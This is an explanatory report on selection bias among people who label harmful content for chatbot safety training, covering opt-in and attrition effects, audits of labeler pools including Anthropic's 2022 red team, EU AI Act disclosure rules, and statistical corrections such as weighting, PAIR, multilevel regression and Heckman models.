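- GPT-4o-mini applied its own standard. Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with it 85% of the time, but a "less toxic" reply is one that this model scores lower. If its standard is closer to women's than to men's, the models trained on women would get better scores even if both sets of models had learned equally well.
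- All the prompts concerned gender, where men and women may differ more than they do about weapons or fraud. A commercial chatbot has also had far more safety training than these uncensored models, which could leave less room for labelers to matter.

The participants had also selected themselves. Prolific admitted only people with approval ratings above 95%, and the researchers removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing checks on attention, speed or answer patterns. Only 19% of those who remained were conservative.

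### Majority voting against keeping disagreement

The same study compared five ways of turning several people's ratings into training data. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed at least slightly on roughly 85% of replies.

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, including conflicting ones | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
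| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 ÷ 0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information about safety.

Some of the advantage probably comes from having more data. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 to learn from, while majority voting left one per reply, or 1,761. Keeping only unanimous replies would have left about 260, which may be enough to explain why that method did poorly.

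Averaging is the fairer comparison with majority voting because it also leaves one rating per reply, and it still reduced toxicity 45% more. The amount of data therefore can't be the whole explanation. The rating scale may also contribute. With three raters and five possible answers, all three will often choose differently, and the researchers broke such ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater. Yes-or-no labels from an odd number of raters can't tie, so the 53% may not carry over to projects that use them.

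The result also doesn't show that minority views reached the trained model. A chatbot can become less toxic because its training data are less noisy, without learning anything about who objected to what. To find out whether minority views had an effect, researchers would need to check whether people in the minority found the new replies more acceptable than those from the majority-vote model.

### Do other choices matter more?

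A skeptic could accept all this and still argue that labelers' views have little influence compared with the developer's written policies, the model's pretraining and the technical design.

Ali and colleagues' own results support the skeptic on design. The team also compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several replies to the same prompt against one another.

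| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point or yes-or-no scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating or the majority rating | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

The design of the labeling form also affects classifiers. Eckman and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Kern and colleagues, models trained on labels from a two-screen form did better on several measures than models trained on labels from a single-screen form.

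But these rankings depend on which groups the researchers compared. Men and women differed only slightly in their ratings, and people who accept harm labeling could differ more from those who refuse it. A better training method also makes a chatbot follow its labelers more closely, which helps only if those labelers are the right people to follow.

The evidence on pretraining is more mixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reversed Ali and colleagues' design by keeping the preference data and training settings the same and changing the underlying language model. The resulting reward models had systematic and durable differences in values. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that they slightly favor text written by the language model they were built from, whatever data they learned from. The data also had an effect, since reward models trained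 on preference data from the Tulu project favored Tulu models' text more. Pretraining seems to add its own bias without erasing the labelers' influence. In Ali and colleagues' study, the group differences were consistent across all seven models.

The argument from written policy is strongest where the developer never wanted labelers' own opinions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the "extension" model, in which labelers apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could handle. It places OpenAI's InstructGPT in this category, along with an earlier text-summarization project whose researchers wanted summaries that were good "according to our judgments". In such a project, self-selection matters mainly if it changes how well labelers apply the policy.

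A policy has to be detailed and well enforced to have this effect. Ali and colleagues gave every participant a definition of toxicity, and people still disagreed about most replies. The BeaverTails crowdworkers needed two months of checking before they reliably agreed with the researchers, and Anthropic's 2022 red teamers had no definition to follow.

### An experiment on opting in and quitting

All the group comparisons above are proxies for self-selection. They divide people by gender, race, politics, age, education or language, whereas opt-in rules and attrition select for willingness to do the work. Training a model on women's ratings doesn't show how it would have differed if the women who refuse such work had rated the replies too.

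Existing preference data can't settle this either. *BA-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for reducing the effect of labelers' biases on chatbots, points out that such data reveal these biases only up to a common offset. The data can show that one labeler tolerates insults more than another, but not that everyone in the pool tolerates them more than the public does, because the data would look the same if insults were less harmful.

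A direct test would need labels from people before they accept or refuse safety work. It could start with people hired for general labeling, like the contractors in DeepMind's study, who could opt out of labeling toxic text.

1. Everyone labels the same mild but contested texts in random order, with the right to skip any of them.
2. The researchers offer everyone real, paid work on harmful material, with a full warning, and record who accepts.
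3. They train one set of models on labels from the people who accepted, and another on labels from random groups of the same size drawn from everyone. The texts and the number of labels per text stay the same.
4. They repeat the training many times with fresh draws of people, so that the results reflect differences between people as well as chance in training.
5. They compare the models on new contested texts, using labels from everyone as the standard.

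The researchers could use the same first-session labels to isolate the effect of attrition. After three months, they would train models on the first-session labels of the people still working and compare them with models trained on the first-session labels of everyone who started. Because all the labels would date from the first session, fatigue and desensitization on the job could not explain any difference.

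A study of 1,000 people could be large enough. Suppose that 380 of them accept the harmful work, and that people's rates of calling texts harmful have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researchers could then estimate the bias from opting in to within about 1.2 points, which is easily precise enough to detect the 5.7 points in the joke example. Showing that the bias changes a model would take more computing, but small models like those in Ali and colleagues' study would be enough.

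Using mild material weakens the experiment. Someone who refuses to look at graphic violence may judge a crude joke just as everyone else does, so the experiment could find no bias even if one exists for the worst content. Short written descriptions of violent or sexual items would be closer to that content while sparing people most of the shock. The experiment would also miss anyone who would never apply for any labeling job.

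## Auditing a harm dataset for selection bias

Few teams will run an experiment like the one above, but anyone with access to a project's records can run easier checks. Most of these work on a finished dataset. A team that starts during labeling can do more, because it can still reach the labelers who leave.

### Naming the population and counting the losses

An auditor should first write down the target population, such as "adults in the United States" or "people in Brazil who use this chatbot". If the project never chose a target population, the auditor can test the data against two or three plausible ones.

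Next, the auditor counts the people at each point where they could drop out. In this invented project, the job listing gave only the pay and hours, so candidates learned about the harmful material from a warning on the next page.

| Stage | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the listing | 4,000 | – |
| Read the content warning | 1,000 | 75% |
| Accepted the job | 380 | 62% |
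| Passed the entry test | 300 | 21% |
| Still working after three months | 210 | 30% |
| Labels kept after quality checks | 200 | 5% |

An auditor can't prove bias from these counts but can use them to decide where to look. The largest loss, the 75% who ignored the listing, came before anyone knew the subject, so the 62% who left after reading the warning deserve more attention.

A project that is still recruiting can estimate how much of that loss the subject causes by offering a random half of the candidates an ordinary labeling job with the same pay and hours. If 50% accept the ordinary job and 38% accept the harm-labeling job, the subject has put off at least 12 of every 100 candidates. The number could be higher, because the subject may also have attracted some who would have declined the ordinary job.

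### Comparing the people who took part

Auditors usually compare the labeler pool with the population on age, sex, race and education, because census figures are easy to find. The studies of labelers' attitudes found that these traits are weak evidence of how someone will label harm. Some labelers may also misreport them. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which some crowdworkers did so to protect their privacy.

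A better comparison uses the labels themselves. The project could pay a random sample of the target population to label a few dozen of its milder texts on the same form, then compare their labels with the pool's. Either way, the auditor should calculate the pool's figures twice, counting each person once and then counting each label once. If the results differ, the most active labelers differ from the rest.

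To check for attrition bias, the auditor compares how people who later left and people who stayed labeled the same texts in their first session. A clear answer is hard to get in a small project. In the earlier example, the 30 people who left called 51% of the texts harmful, and the 70 who stayed called 44% harmful. If people's rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points, so the 7-point gap is only just convincing.

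The last of these checks is to remove the largest contributors' data and retrain the model. Training on less data usually changes a model's behavior, whoever supplied the data, so the auditor also trains models on random subsets of the full dataset, each the same size as the reduced one. If the model trained without the largest contributors differs from all the models trained on random subsets, the original model's behavior depends on a few people's judgment.

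### Following up people who declined

Everything so far leaves out the people who read the warning and declined. Survey researchers handle a similar gap with two-phase sampling. After the original request, they draw a random sample of the people who didn't take part and spend much more money and effort on getting answers from them. Because the sample is random, it can represent everyone who declined.

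The estimate for the population combines the two groups in proportion to their size:

estimated rate = share who accepted × their rate + share who declined × rate in the follow-up sample

In the joke example, 380 of every 1,000 people accepted the work, and 46.3% of them would call the joke harmful. If the project follows up 124 of the 620 who declined, each of them counts as five decliners. Sensitive people make up just over half of the decliners, so about 55.5% of those followed up would call the joke harmful. The estimate is 0.38 × 46.3% + 0.62 × 55.5%, or 52%, which is the population's true rate.

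With answers from 124 people about a single joke, this estimate would be uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way. With a few dozen texts and the same 15-point standard deviation as before, the project could estimate the bias from opting in to within about 2 points.

The decliners have already refused harmful material, so the follow-up must not try to recruit them for the same job again. Auditors could ask, on the page where people decline, whether they would accept an invitation to a short paid task with nothing disturbing in it. That task could use mild texts, or one-sentence descriptions such as "a video of a man kicking a dog". People should be able to skip any item without losing pay. The labelers who accepted the original job must judge the same mild material on the same form, because otherwise the comparison can't separate differences between the people from differences between the tasks.

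Some people will refuse again. If only 60% of the follow-up sample answers, the judgments of roughly 25% of the people who read the warning will still be unknown, down from 62% before the follow-up. The worst-case range of possible population rates then shrinks from 62 percentage points to about 25, ignoring sampling error.

| Check | If there is a difference | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Background of the pool and the population | Labels may be biased, if these groups judge harm differently | The pool may still be unusually tolerant of harmful material |
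| First labels of leavers and stayers | Attrition has changed the pool's standards | People who declined at the start may still differ |
| Retraining without the busiest labelers | The model depends on a few people | The busiest labelers may share a bias with the rest of the pool |
| Follow-up of people who declined | Opting in has biased the labels, by an amount the project can estimate | Opting in may still matter for the worst material |

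### An audit of Anthropic's 2022 red team

Anthropic published enough about its 324 red teamers for an outsider to attempt most of these steps.

Ganguli and colleagues did not name a target population, but they compared the team with US census figures, so the American public is a reasonable choice.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports how many people joined its red team, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork, but not how many read the warning and declined. An outsider therefore can't tell how selective the opt-in stage was.

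Only 115 of the 324 team members answered the demographic survey. The paper's table lists 62 people with a college degree and 12 with a graduate or professional degree, together 64.3% of respondents. (The paper's text gives 66%, and it also differs from the table on the share of White members.) The US figure was 32.9%, so the team appears about twice as likely as the public to have a degree.

Nobody knows the education of the other 209. If none of them had a degree, the share in the whole team would be 74 ÷ 324, or 22.8%. If all of them did, it would be 283 ÷ 324, or 87.3%. The figure for the public lies inside that range, so the survey alone can't prove that the team was better educated.

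The team probably still had a larger share of degree holders than the public. For the two to match, only about 16% of the members who didn't answer the survey could have had degrees, compared with 64% of those who did. A difference that large would be surprising for a short survey, though bounds like these are useful because they don't depend on that judgment.

The share of attacks that graduates wrote is even less certain, because nobody can link the anonymous answers to the attacks. Suppose, as before, that the busiest 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks in equal shares and everyone else shared the rest equally. Graduates could then have written between 5% and 97% of the attacks, depending on how many of the busiest 50 had degrees.

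A small follow-up could have greatly narrowed the first range. Suppose a project records who has answered, separately from the answers, and pays a random 50 of the 209 members who didn't respond to complete the survey. If 20 of the 50 have degrees, the estimate for the whole team is about 49%, give or take 8 points.

Workers could stop after any set of five conversations. Anthropic could compare the first sets of workers who stopped after one set with the first sets of those who continued. But each worker had chosen different topics and judged different replies, so a difference between the two groups might come from the topics. Having everyone judge the same few pairs of replies at the start would have avoided this problem.

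The reward model's harm comparisons came from the 17,739 attacks on one version of the assistant. If the 50 busiest people wrote 80% of those too, removing their work would leave about 3,500 attacks. To test how much these people influence the reward model, an auditor would train one model on the remaining attacks and several others on random sets of the same size, then compare how the models score the same contested replies.

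**Missing harms.** Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 transcripts with up to two of 20 topics. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, while child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common. Red teamers could avoid topics that upset them, and many people would avoid the rarer ones, but hate speech may also simply come to mind first. The tag "Other" was common too, so the list left out some harms. An auditor should bring a list of harms from outside the project and count how many different people wrote about each one.

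The published record therefore neither establishes selection bias in this dataset nor rules it out. Most of the missing information could have been collected easily in 2022 but would be hard to recover now.

### Why common reassurances are weak

Project teams often cite high agreement between labelers as evidence of quality. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It points out that labelers can agree while all misunderstanding a concept in the same way. Selection can have a similar effect, since agreement rises when the people who see things differently leave.

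Agreement among reviewers is hard to interpret, as in Anthropic's review job. The researchers reduced each rating of an attack to success or failure and measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was 0.49 when they included the red teamer's own rating and 0.55 among the three reviewers alone. Red teamers may judge their own attacks differently from other people. But the reviewers all came from Upwork and could discuss examples in a shared chat channel, so they may have picked up one another's standards. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that their standards were closer to the public's.

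Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that agreement between labelers doesn't guarantee correct labels, but they still aimed for high agreement because they felt outsiders wouldn't accept their data without it. Researchers much less often check whether labelers agree with their own earlier answers. Harvey and colleagues cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-technology research reported doing this. One interviewee doubted that anyone ever had. Even this check covers only the people in the pool, who could be too lenient each time they label.

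A large number of labels is no more reassuring, since even 1,000 equally busy labelers could all be people who don't mind reading slurs.

A demographic table that looks diverse rules out the crudest failures, such as a team with no women. But the table may cover only the people who chose to answer, as it did for the red team. It could also match the census exactly on age, sex and race even though everyone in it had accepted a job that most people like them would refuse.

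### Documentation standards

Auditors depend on what projects write down. Harvey and colleagues report that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all, even though researchers have proposed plenty of templates for doing so.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is the template closest to this subject. Its 25 questions cover task wording, labeler selection, the platform, the analysis of disagreement and the release of the data. Dataset creators have to state, among other things, whose perspectives they favored, whether they selected labelers by demographics, and whether the labelers include members of the communities affected by the resulting model. None of the questions covers how many people they invited, or how many refused or quit.

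In the same paper's worked example, an imaginary team wants toxicity labels for 20,000 tweets and recruits people who have experienced online harassment. It pays well, warns them that the task could bring back past trauma, and makes sure that at least 10% of them are over 65. The design is careful and the completed form looks excellent, but the people the team most wants also have the most reason to decline after reading the warning, and the form doesn't show how many did.

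Two other proposals also focus on describing the people who took part. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) recommends publishing summary demographics of the labelers, and each person's labels as well as the combined one. If each labeler has a code, outsiders could use the individual labels to run several of the checks above. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, include the annotators' demographics and training.

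Pollsters have gone further in disclosing how they recruit people. In 2014 the American Association for Public Opinion Research started a Transparency Initiative, whose members agree to disclose their question wording and order, how they recruited respondents and how they weighted the answers. Eckman and colleagues want similar openness about labels, and cite evidence that member firms' polls have been more accurate than other firms'. They treat willingness to disclose as a sign of quality. This is more cautious than claiming that disclosure improves polls, because better pollsters may be more willing to join.

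A labeling project could adopt CrowdWorkSheets and add a table of counts like the one at the start of this section. It may need to get some of the counts from others. On an open marketplace, only the platform may know how many people saw a listing, and a vendor may hold the records of who refused harmful work. A developer that wants these figures should require them in the contract before recruitment begins.

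### What developers disclose

Anthropic's system cards and the press reports described earlier cover its vendors and the size of its workforce, but they don't include enough information to calculate a refusal or dropout rate. *Decoding Alignment* could not find out how OpenAI had selected labelers for GPT-4. Other developers' reports may go further. Readers can check them for three numbers: how many people the developer or its vendors offered harmful work, how many refused it, and how many left before the end.

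### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require developers to publish any of those three numbers. Its strictest data rules apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of these systems must manage how they label and combine data, state what the data are supposed to measure, and look for biases that could threaten safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. To judge this, a regulator could reasonably ask who supplied the labels, though the wording concerns the data and the people the system will be used on.

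Most harm datasets probably fall outside these rules. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because its developer trained it on harm labels. The rules are also not yet in force. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 gave companies more time. For systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

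Separate rules for general-purpose models, including the large chatbot models, have applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not delay them. Developers must document how they "obtained and selected" their training data, according to Prighter's *Annex XI*. That wording could cover how labelers were recruited, but it doesn't mention labelers. The public would not see this documentation, because developers give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. Developers must also publish a summary, but the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes it as a summary of the content used for training, not of the people who judged it. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2, 2026, although models on the market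 before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

One of the amendments may make audits easier. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and models, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary, and with safeguards. Its explanation of the change concerns bias in AI systems and doesn't mention labelers, so a project would need legal advice before relying on it to ask its labelers about their religion.

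## Correcting a skewed labeler pool

A team that finds a skewed labeler pool, or can't rule one out, should first try to get labels from the people it missed. Statistical corrections come later because they use existing labels in place of labels from people who may judge differently. The table lists the remedies in the order to try them.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit differently | Time, money and new ways to reach people | Some people will still refuse |
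| Cap each person's share | A code that stays with each labeler | Brings in nobody new |
| Weight the labels | Labelers' traits, and population figures for the same traits | Corrects only for those traits |
| Model individual labelers | Many labels from each person | Can't learn from people who never took part |
| Report a range | A count of the people who declined | The range may be too wide to settle the question |

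### Recruiting differently

In the joke example, 20% of sensitive people and 50% of everyone else opted in, so 46.3% of the pool would call the joke harmful, compared with 52% of the population. If partial payment and separate consent for each kind of content raised the sensitive group's opt-in rate to 30%, the pool's figure would rise to 48.6%, which removes about two-fifths of the bias. The project could do this without knowing which labelers were sensitive.

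Eckman and colleagues (2024) doubt that labeling projects can recruit as broadly as surveys try to, because many people have no interest in labeling data for AI. They also consider training labelers so that their backgrounds affect their labels less, but expect this to be expensive and hard to scale. For harm labels, such training would also replace the labelers' own judgment with the project's definition, which is useful only if the project wants labelers to apply a policy.

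Spreading recruitment widely is easier. In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024) had Americans judge the accuracy of tweets about COVID-19. They set quotas for age and gender, and accepted at most 100 people from any state and one from any ZIP code. The sample was fairly representative on the traits they measured, but it didn't match how the country had voted in 2020. Much of the recruitment was also wasted, since only 2,030 of the 5,154 people recruited passed the attention checks and finished.

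### Capping each person's share

Everyone in that study judged 20 tweets, so nobody could dominate the results. Anthropic's 2022 red team had no such limit, and about 50 of its 324 members wrote about 80% of the attacks.

If Anthropic had capped each person at 200 attacks, the effective number of labelers would have risen from 77 to about 142. This assumes that the busiest 50 people each made the same number of attacks, and that the others each made the same smaller number. The cap would also have cut more than half of the project's 38,961 attacks. Replacing them by adding similar recruits would have raised the number of people needed from 324 to about 710.

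If the labels have already been collected, a project can keep them all and divide each label's weight by the number of labels its labeler supplied. Each person then counts equally, so one label from someone who tried the job once, which may have been a mistake, has as much influence as hundreds of labels from someone else. Capping each person's total weight is a reasonable compromise.

Neither method brings back people who left or never joined. In the earlier attrition example, lenient labelers who did twice as much work as the others pulled the rate down from 44.3% to 42.3%. A cap could bring it back to 44.3%, but that would still be 7.7 percentage points below the population's rate.

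### Weighting, and copying labels with PAIR

To weight a pool, a project divides each group's share of the population by its share of the pool. In the joke example, sensitive people are 40% of the population and 21% of the pool, so each of their labels gets a weight of 1.9. Everyone else's labels get a weight of 0.76. The weighted rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40%, or 52%, which is the true rate for the population.

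Weighting makes the result somewhat less precise, because it now depends more heavily on fewer people. The formula for the effective number of labelers shows that 380 labelers with these weights are only as informative as about 312 equally weighted ones, which reduces the effective sample by about 18%.

Software for training models doesn't always accept weights. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) works without them by copying labels. Its four steps are shown here with numbers from a 2025 simulation by Eckman and colleagues, in which half the population was strict but strict people supplied only three of every nine labels.

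1. Calculate the weights. Strict labels get 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5, and lenient labels get 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same number. Multiplying by 4/3 turns them into 2 and 1.
3. Round the weights to whole numbers, which changes nothing in this case.
4. Put each label into the training data as many times as its weight. Each tweet now has six strict labels, three of them copies, and six lenient ones.

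Rounding can matter more in real data. The weights in the joke example have a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Rounding this to 2 to 1 gives a rate of 50.4%, and rounding it to 3 to 1 gives 53.3%. Scaling the weights to 5 and 2 gives exactly 52% but makes the dataset much larger.

For offensive language, skewed pools had worsened the classifier's calibration (the accuracy of its probabilities) but barely changed its F1 score. PAIR brought the calibration error close to that of a classifier trained on a representative pool, even at the largest gap, where strict people were up to 30 percentage points more likely to flag a tweet than the original labelers and lenient people up to 30 points less likely.

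The results for hate speech were unstable. Only about 17% of the original labels marked hate speech, and PAIR didn't clearly improve either measure. For some gap sizes, the classifiers trained on skewed pools were better calibrated than the one trained on the representative pool. PAIR did seem to help on the 360 tweets that divided the original labelers most evenly. The researchers trained each classifier five times but simulated the labels only once for each setting, so some of the instability could come from that one draw.

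This was an easy test for PAIR. The researchers invented the two types of labeler, knew who belonged to each and knew the population's exact mix. No other difference between people affected the labels. The simulation therefore shows that copying labels works when the weights are right, but a real project would still have to find the right weights.

Every tweet in the simulation also had strict labels that could be copied. If a project collected three labels per text from the pool in the joke example, about 49% of its texts would have no label from a sensitive person. Copying couldn't correct the labels of those texts, but it could still balance the training data as a whole, and a classifier might learn the right average from similar texts.

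### When the project can't see the right trait

Few projects know which labelers are sensitive. Suppose that this one knows only which of two demographic groups each person belongs to.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Sensitive members | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Opt-in rate | 35% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of the pool | 46% | 54% | 100% |
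| Whole group: would call the joke harmful | 55% | 49% | 52% |
| Pool members: would call the joke harmful | 48.6% | 44.4% | 46.3% |

Weighting the two groups equally moves the rate from 46.3% to 46.5%, removing 0.2 points of a 5.7-point bias. One group has far more sensitive members than the other, but weighting changes little because the groups were nearly balanced to begin with. Most of the bias arises inside each group, where sensitive people are less likely to opt in, and demographic weights don't correct for that. A table of the weighted pool's demographics would match the population perfectly even though 5.5 points of bias remain.

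Weighting by an attitude question would remove more of the bias. Suppose the project asks labelers whether crude jokes upset them, and their answers correctly classify 90% of sensitive people and 90% of everyone else. Weighting by those answers gives 49.4%, which removes just over half of the bias. A census won't include this question, so the project would have to ask it of a random sample of the population. It would also need to know beforehand that this attitude affects both who opts in and how they label, which is why Eckman and colleagues recommend starting with research into what motivates labelers.

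### Small groups and false answers

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only two of a project's 200 labelers. Each of the two gets a weight of 10, so together they account for a tenth of every result, and the effective number of labelers falls from 200 to 110. If one of them is unusually lenient, that will skew the project's estimate of the whole group's views.

Limiting the weight to 5 would raise the effective number to about 169 but reduce the group's influence to about 5%. Survey researchers often accept this kind of trade-off, and a project that does so should report the limit it chose.

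False answers about group membership distort the data most for small groups. If five of 1,000 labelers belong to a group and 1% of the other 995 falsely claim to, about two-thirds of the apparent members are outsiders. Giving the group more weight would then mostly amplify the labels of people who don't belong to it.

Many labelers don't answer demographic questions. In the safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analyzed, 44 of 252 raters didn't report their race. Anonymous surveys, such as the one 21 labelers answered for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), can't be used to weight ratings either, because the answers can't be matched to individual labelers.

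### A test on chatbot preferences

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested corrections on real ratings of chatbot replies from a public dataset called PRISM. The ratings came from 1,394 people in several countries and covered many subjects besides harm. The target population was American adults.

One group of researchers borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies called sortition, a lottery that picks a panel to match the population on chosen traits. They used seven traits, including age, religion and education. They trained one model only on ratings from a panel of 145 people, and another on everyone's ratings, weighting each person by their chance of being picked for such a panel. In both methods, rating more replies did not give a person more influence.

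The researchers then asked the models 3,000 questions based on 75 rules for chatbots that about 1,000 Americans helped write. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, ranked the answers by how well they followed the rules. The largest weighted model beat the uncorrected one 52.0% of the time, and the panel's model beat the uncorrected one 61.8% of the time.

Weighting therefore helped only slightly, and some of that gain may have come from giving each person an equal share, which wasn't done when training the uncorrected model. Better representation probably doesn't explain the panel's larger advantage, because Sana and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same training objective on average over all possible panels. They drew only one panel, and it may have been a lucky one. The panel's model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the models trained on everyone.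 They retrained the panel's model for fewer steps and got the same ranking, which makes the extra repetition a less likely explanation.

Using only the panel meant discarding 90% of the data. The panel's demographics matched those of American adults, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and the rest were from Britain and elsewhere. A panel drawn from existing labelers also can't replace new recruitment, because everyone on it had already chosen to take part.

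### Filling in small groups with a model

Multilevel regression with post-stratification estimates the views of many small groups without relying entirely on the few people in each. It has two steps.

First, the project fits a multilevel model that predicts labels from people's traits. The model pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when the group is small. Suppose people call 46% of texts harmful on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between people in the same group and 5 points between group averages. If two labelers from a group average 70%, the model's estimate for that group is about 50%. If 50 labelers average 70%, the estimate is about 66%.

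Second, the project predicts a rate for every combination of traits, such as women over 50 with a degree, and averages the predictions according to how many people in the population have each combination:

estimated rate = sum of (share of the population × predicted rate)

This is safer than giving two people a weight of 10, but it makes a small group that really is unusual look more ordinary than it is. The method also has the main limitation of weighting, which is the assumption that people who declined would label like people with the same traits who accepted. If the model includes only the two demographic groups in the joke example, its estimate will therefore also be about 46.5%.

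*Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), which covers a poll in Belarus, cites Buttice and Highton (2013) on when the method succeeds. The method's success depended most on having regional variables that strongly predict opinion, and on how much opinion differed between regions compared with within them. Even where it did poorly, it was more accurate than the raw average for each region.

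t'Serstevens and colleagues applied the method to their accuracy ratings. They had seven or eight ratings for each of 5,513 tweets. Ordinary demographic weights hardly changed the scores, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the raw averages. The model's population scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with them. The model found no general effect of age, gender or party on how accurate people thought tweets were, but Democrats and Republicans differed on particular topics. Nobody knows how the whole country would have rated these tweets, so the study can't show whether the model's scores were closer to the truth.

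The second step needs to know how many people have each combination of traits, and censuses often publish only separate totals. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, proposes reporting every estimate that fits the totals. Suppose that half the population are women and half are over 50, and that the model predicts these rates:

| | Over 50 | 50 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 50% |
| Men | 40% | 40% |

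The population's rate is 55% if every woman is over 50 and 45% if none is. Assuming that age and gender are unrelated gives 50%, which looks precise but depends on that assumption. Rough knowledge narrows the range considerably, to 49–51% if women over 50 are known to make up between 20% and 30% of the population. Marbach calculated such ranges for Swiss referendums and found them narrow enough to separate regions with high support from those with low support. The ranges don't account for the possibility that people who took part judge differently from people with the same traits who didn't.

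### Learning from how willing people were

Weighting and multilevel models assume that the traits the project measured explain which labels are missing. Selection models don't require that assumption. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (2011) credits Heckman with developing the best-known version in 1979, for economic data on who works.

A Heckman model uses one equation to predict whether a person takes part and another to predict their answer. It also estimates the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. A negative correlation would mean that people who were less willing to take part than their traits suggest were also more likely to call texts harmful.

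Researchers usually fit the model in two stages. They first use data on everyone, including people who declined, to estimate each person's chance of taking part. For each labeler, they then calculate the average unexplained willingness to take part among people with the same traits who accepted. Adding that number to the second equation separates the effect of selection from the effects of other traits.

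The Heckman selection model needs a variable that affects whether people take part but doesn't affect their answers. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) calls this requirement the exclusion restriction. A project could meet it by randomly varying the pay it offers candidates.

Suppose the usual offer of $15 an hour attracts 38% of people, as in the joke example, and an offer of $30 attracts 45% of sensitive people and 70% of everyone else, or 60% overall. In the larger pool, 49% would call the joke harmful. Among the 22% of people who accept only the higher offer, the rate must therefore be about 54%, which suggests that reluctant people are stricter. If the remaining 40% judged the joke as this group did, the population's rate would be about 51%, close to the true 52%. A Heckman model would extend the trend, assuming that its two error terms follow bell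 curves.

The correction works only if pay doesn't change how people label. If better-paid people read more carefully, the estimated effect of selection will include the effect of that care. Paying everyone the higher rate once they have accepted would reduce this problem and be fairer. The project also needs records of everyone who saw each offer, which open platforms may not provide. Without a variable such as randomly assigned pay, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumption of bell curves, which can't be checked using the labels. For yes-or-no labels, the second equation also has to predict a probability, which requires a variant of the model called a bivariate probit.

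### Modeling individual labelers

A project with many labels from each person can try to predict how every labeler would judge a new text and then choose whose predicted judgments count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this for toxic comments in *Jury Learning*. A developer might ask for a jury of 12 with six women and six men, including three Black members. The system picks labelers who fit, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and uses the median result.

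Their system combined a language model with the kind of software that streaming services use to recommend films. They trained it on the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. It learned from each comment and from the labeler's demographic groups and past ratings.

On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual people's ratings were off by 0.90 on average. A version of the new system that used only people's demographic groups was off by 0.81, and the full system, which also used their past ratings, was off by 0.61. The error for Black labelers fell from 1.12 to 0.65. So people's past ratings helped more than their demographics did. The test used new comments rated by labelers whose past ratings the system already had, so it doesn't show how well the system would predict the ratings of people outside the pool.

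Later results mostly support the emphasis on individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* used the same toxicity data and found no significant benefit from adding demographic groups to a model that already learned from individual labelers. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), however, found a substantial benefit from combining several traits instead of using one at a time. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) got about equally good predictions from people's true demographics and from demographics guessed from their other survey answers, which suggests that those answers already contained most of the useful information.

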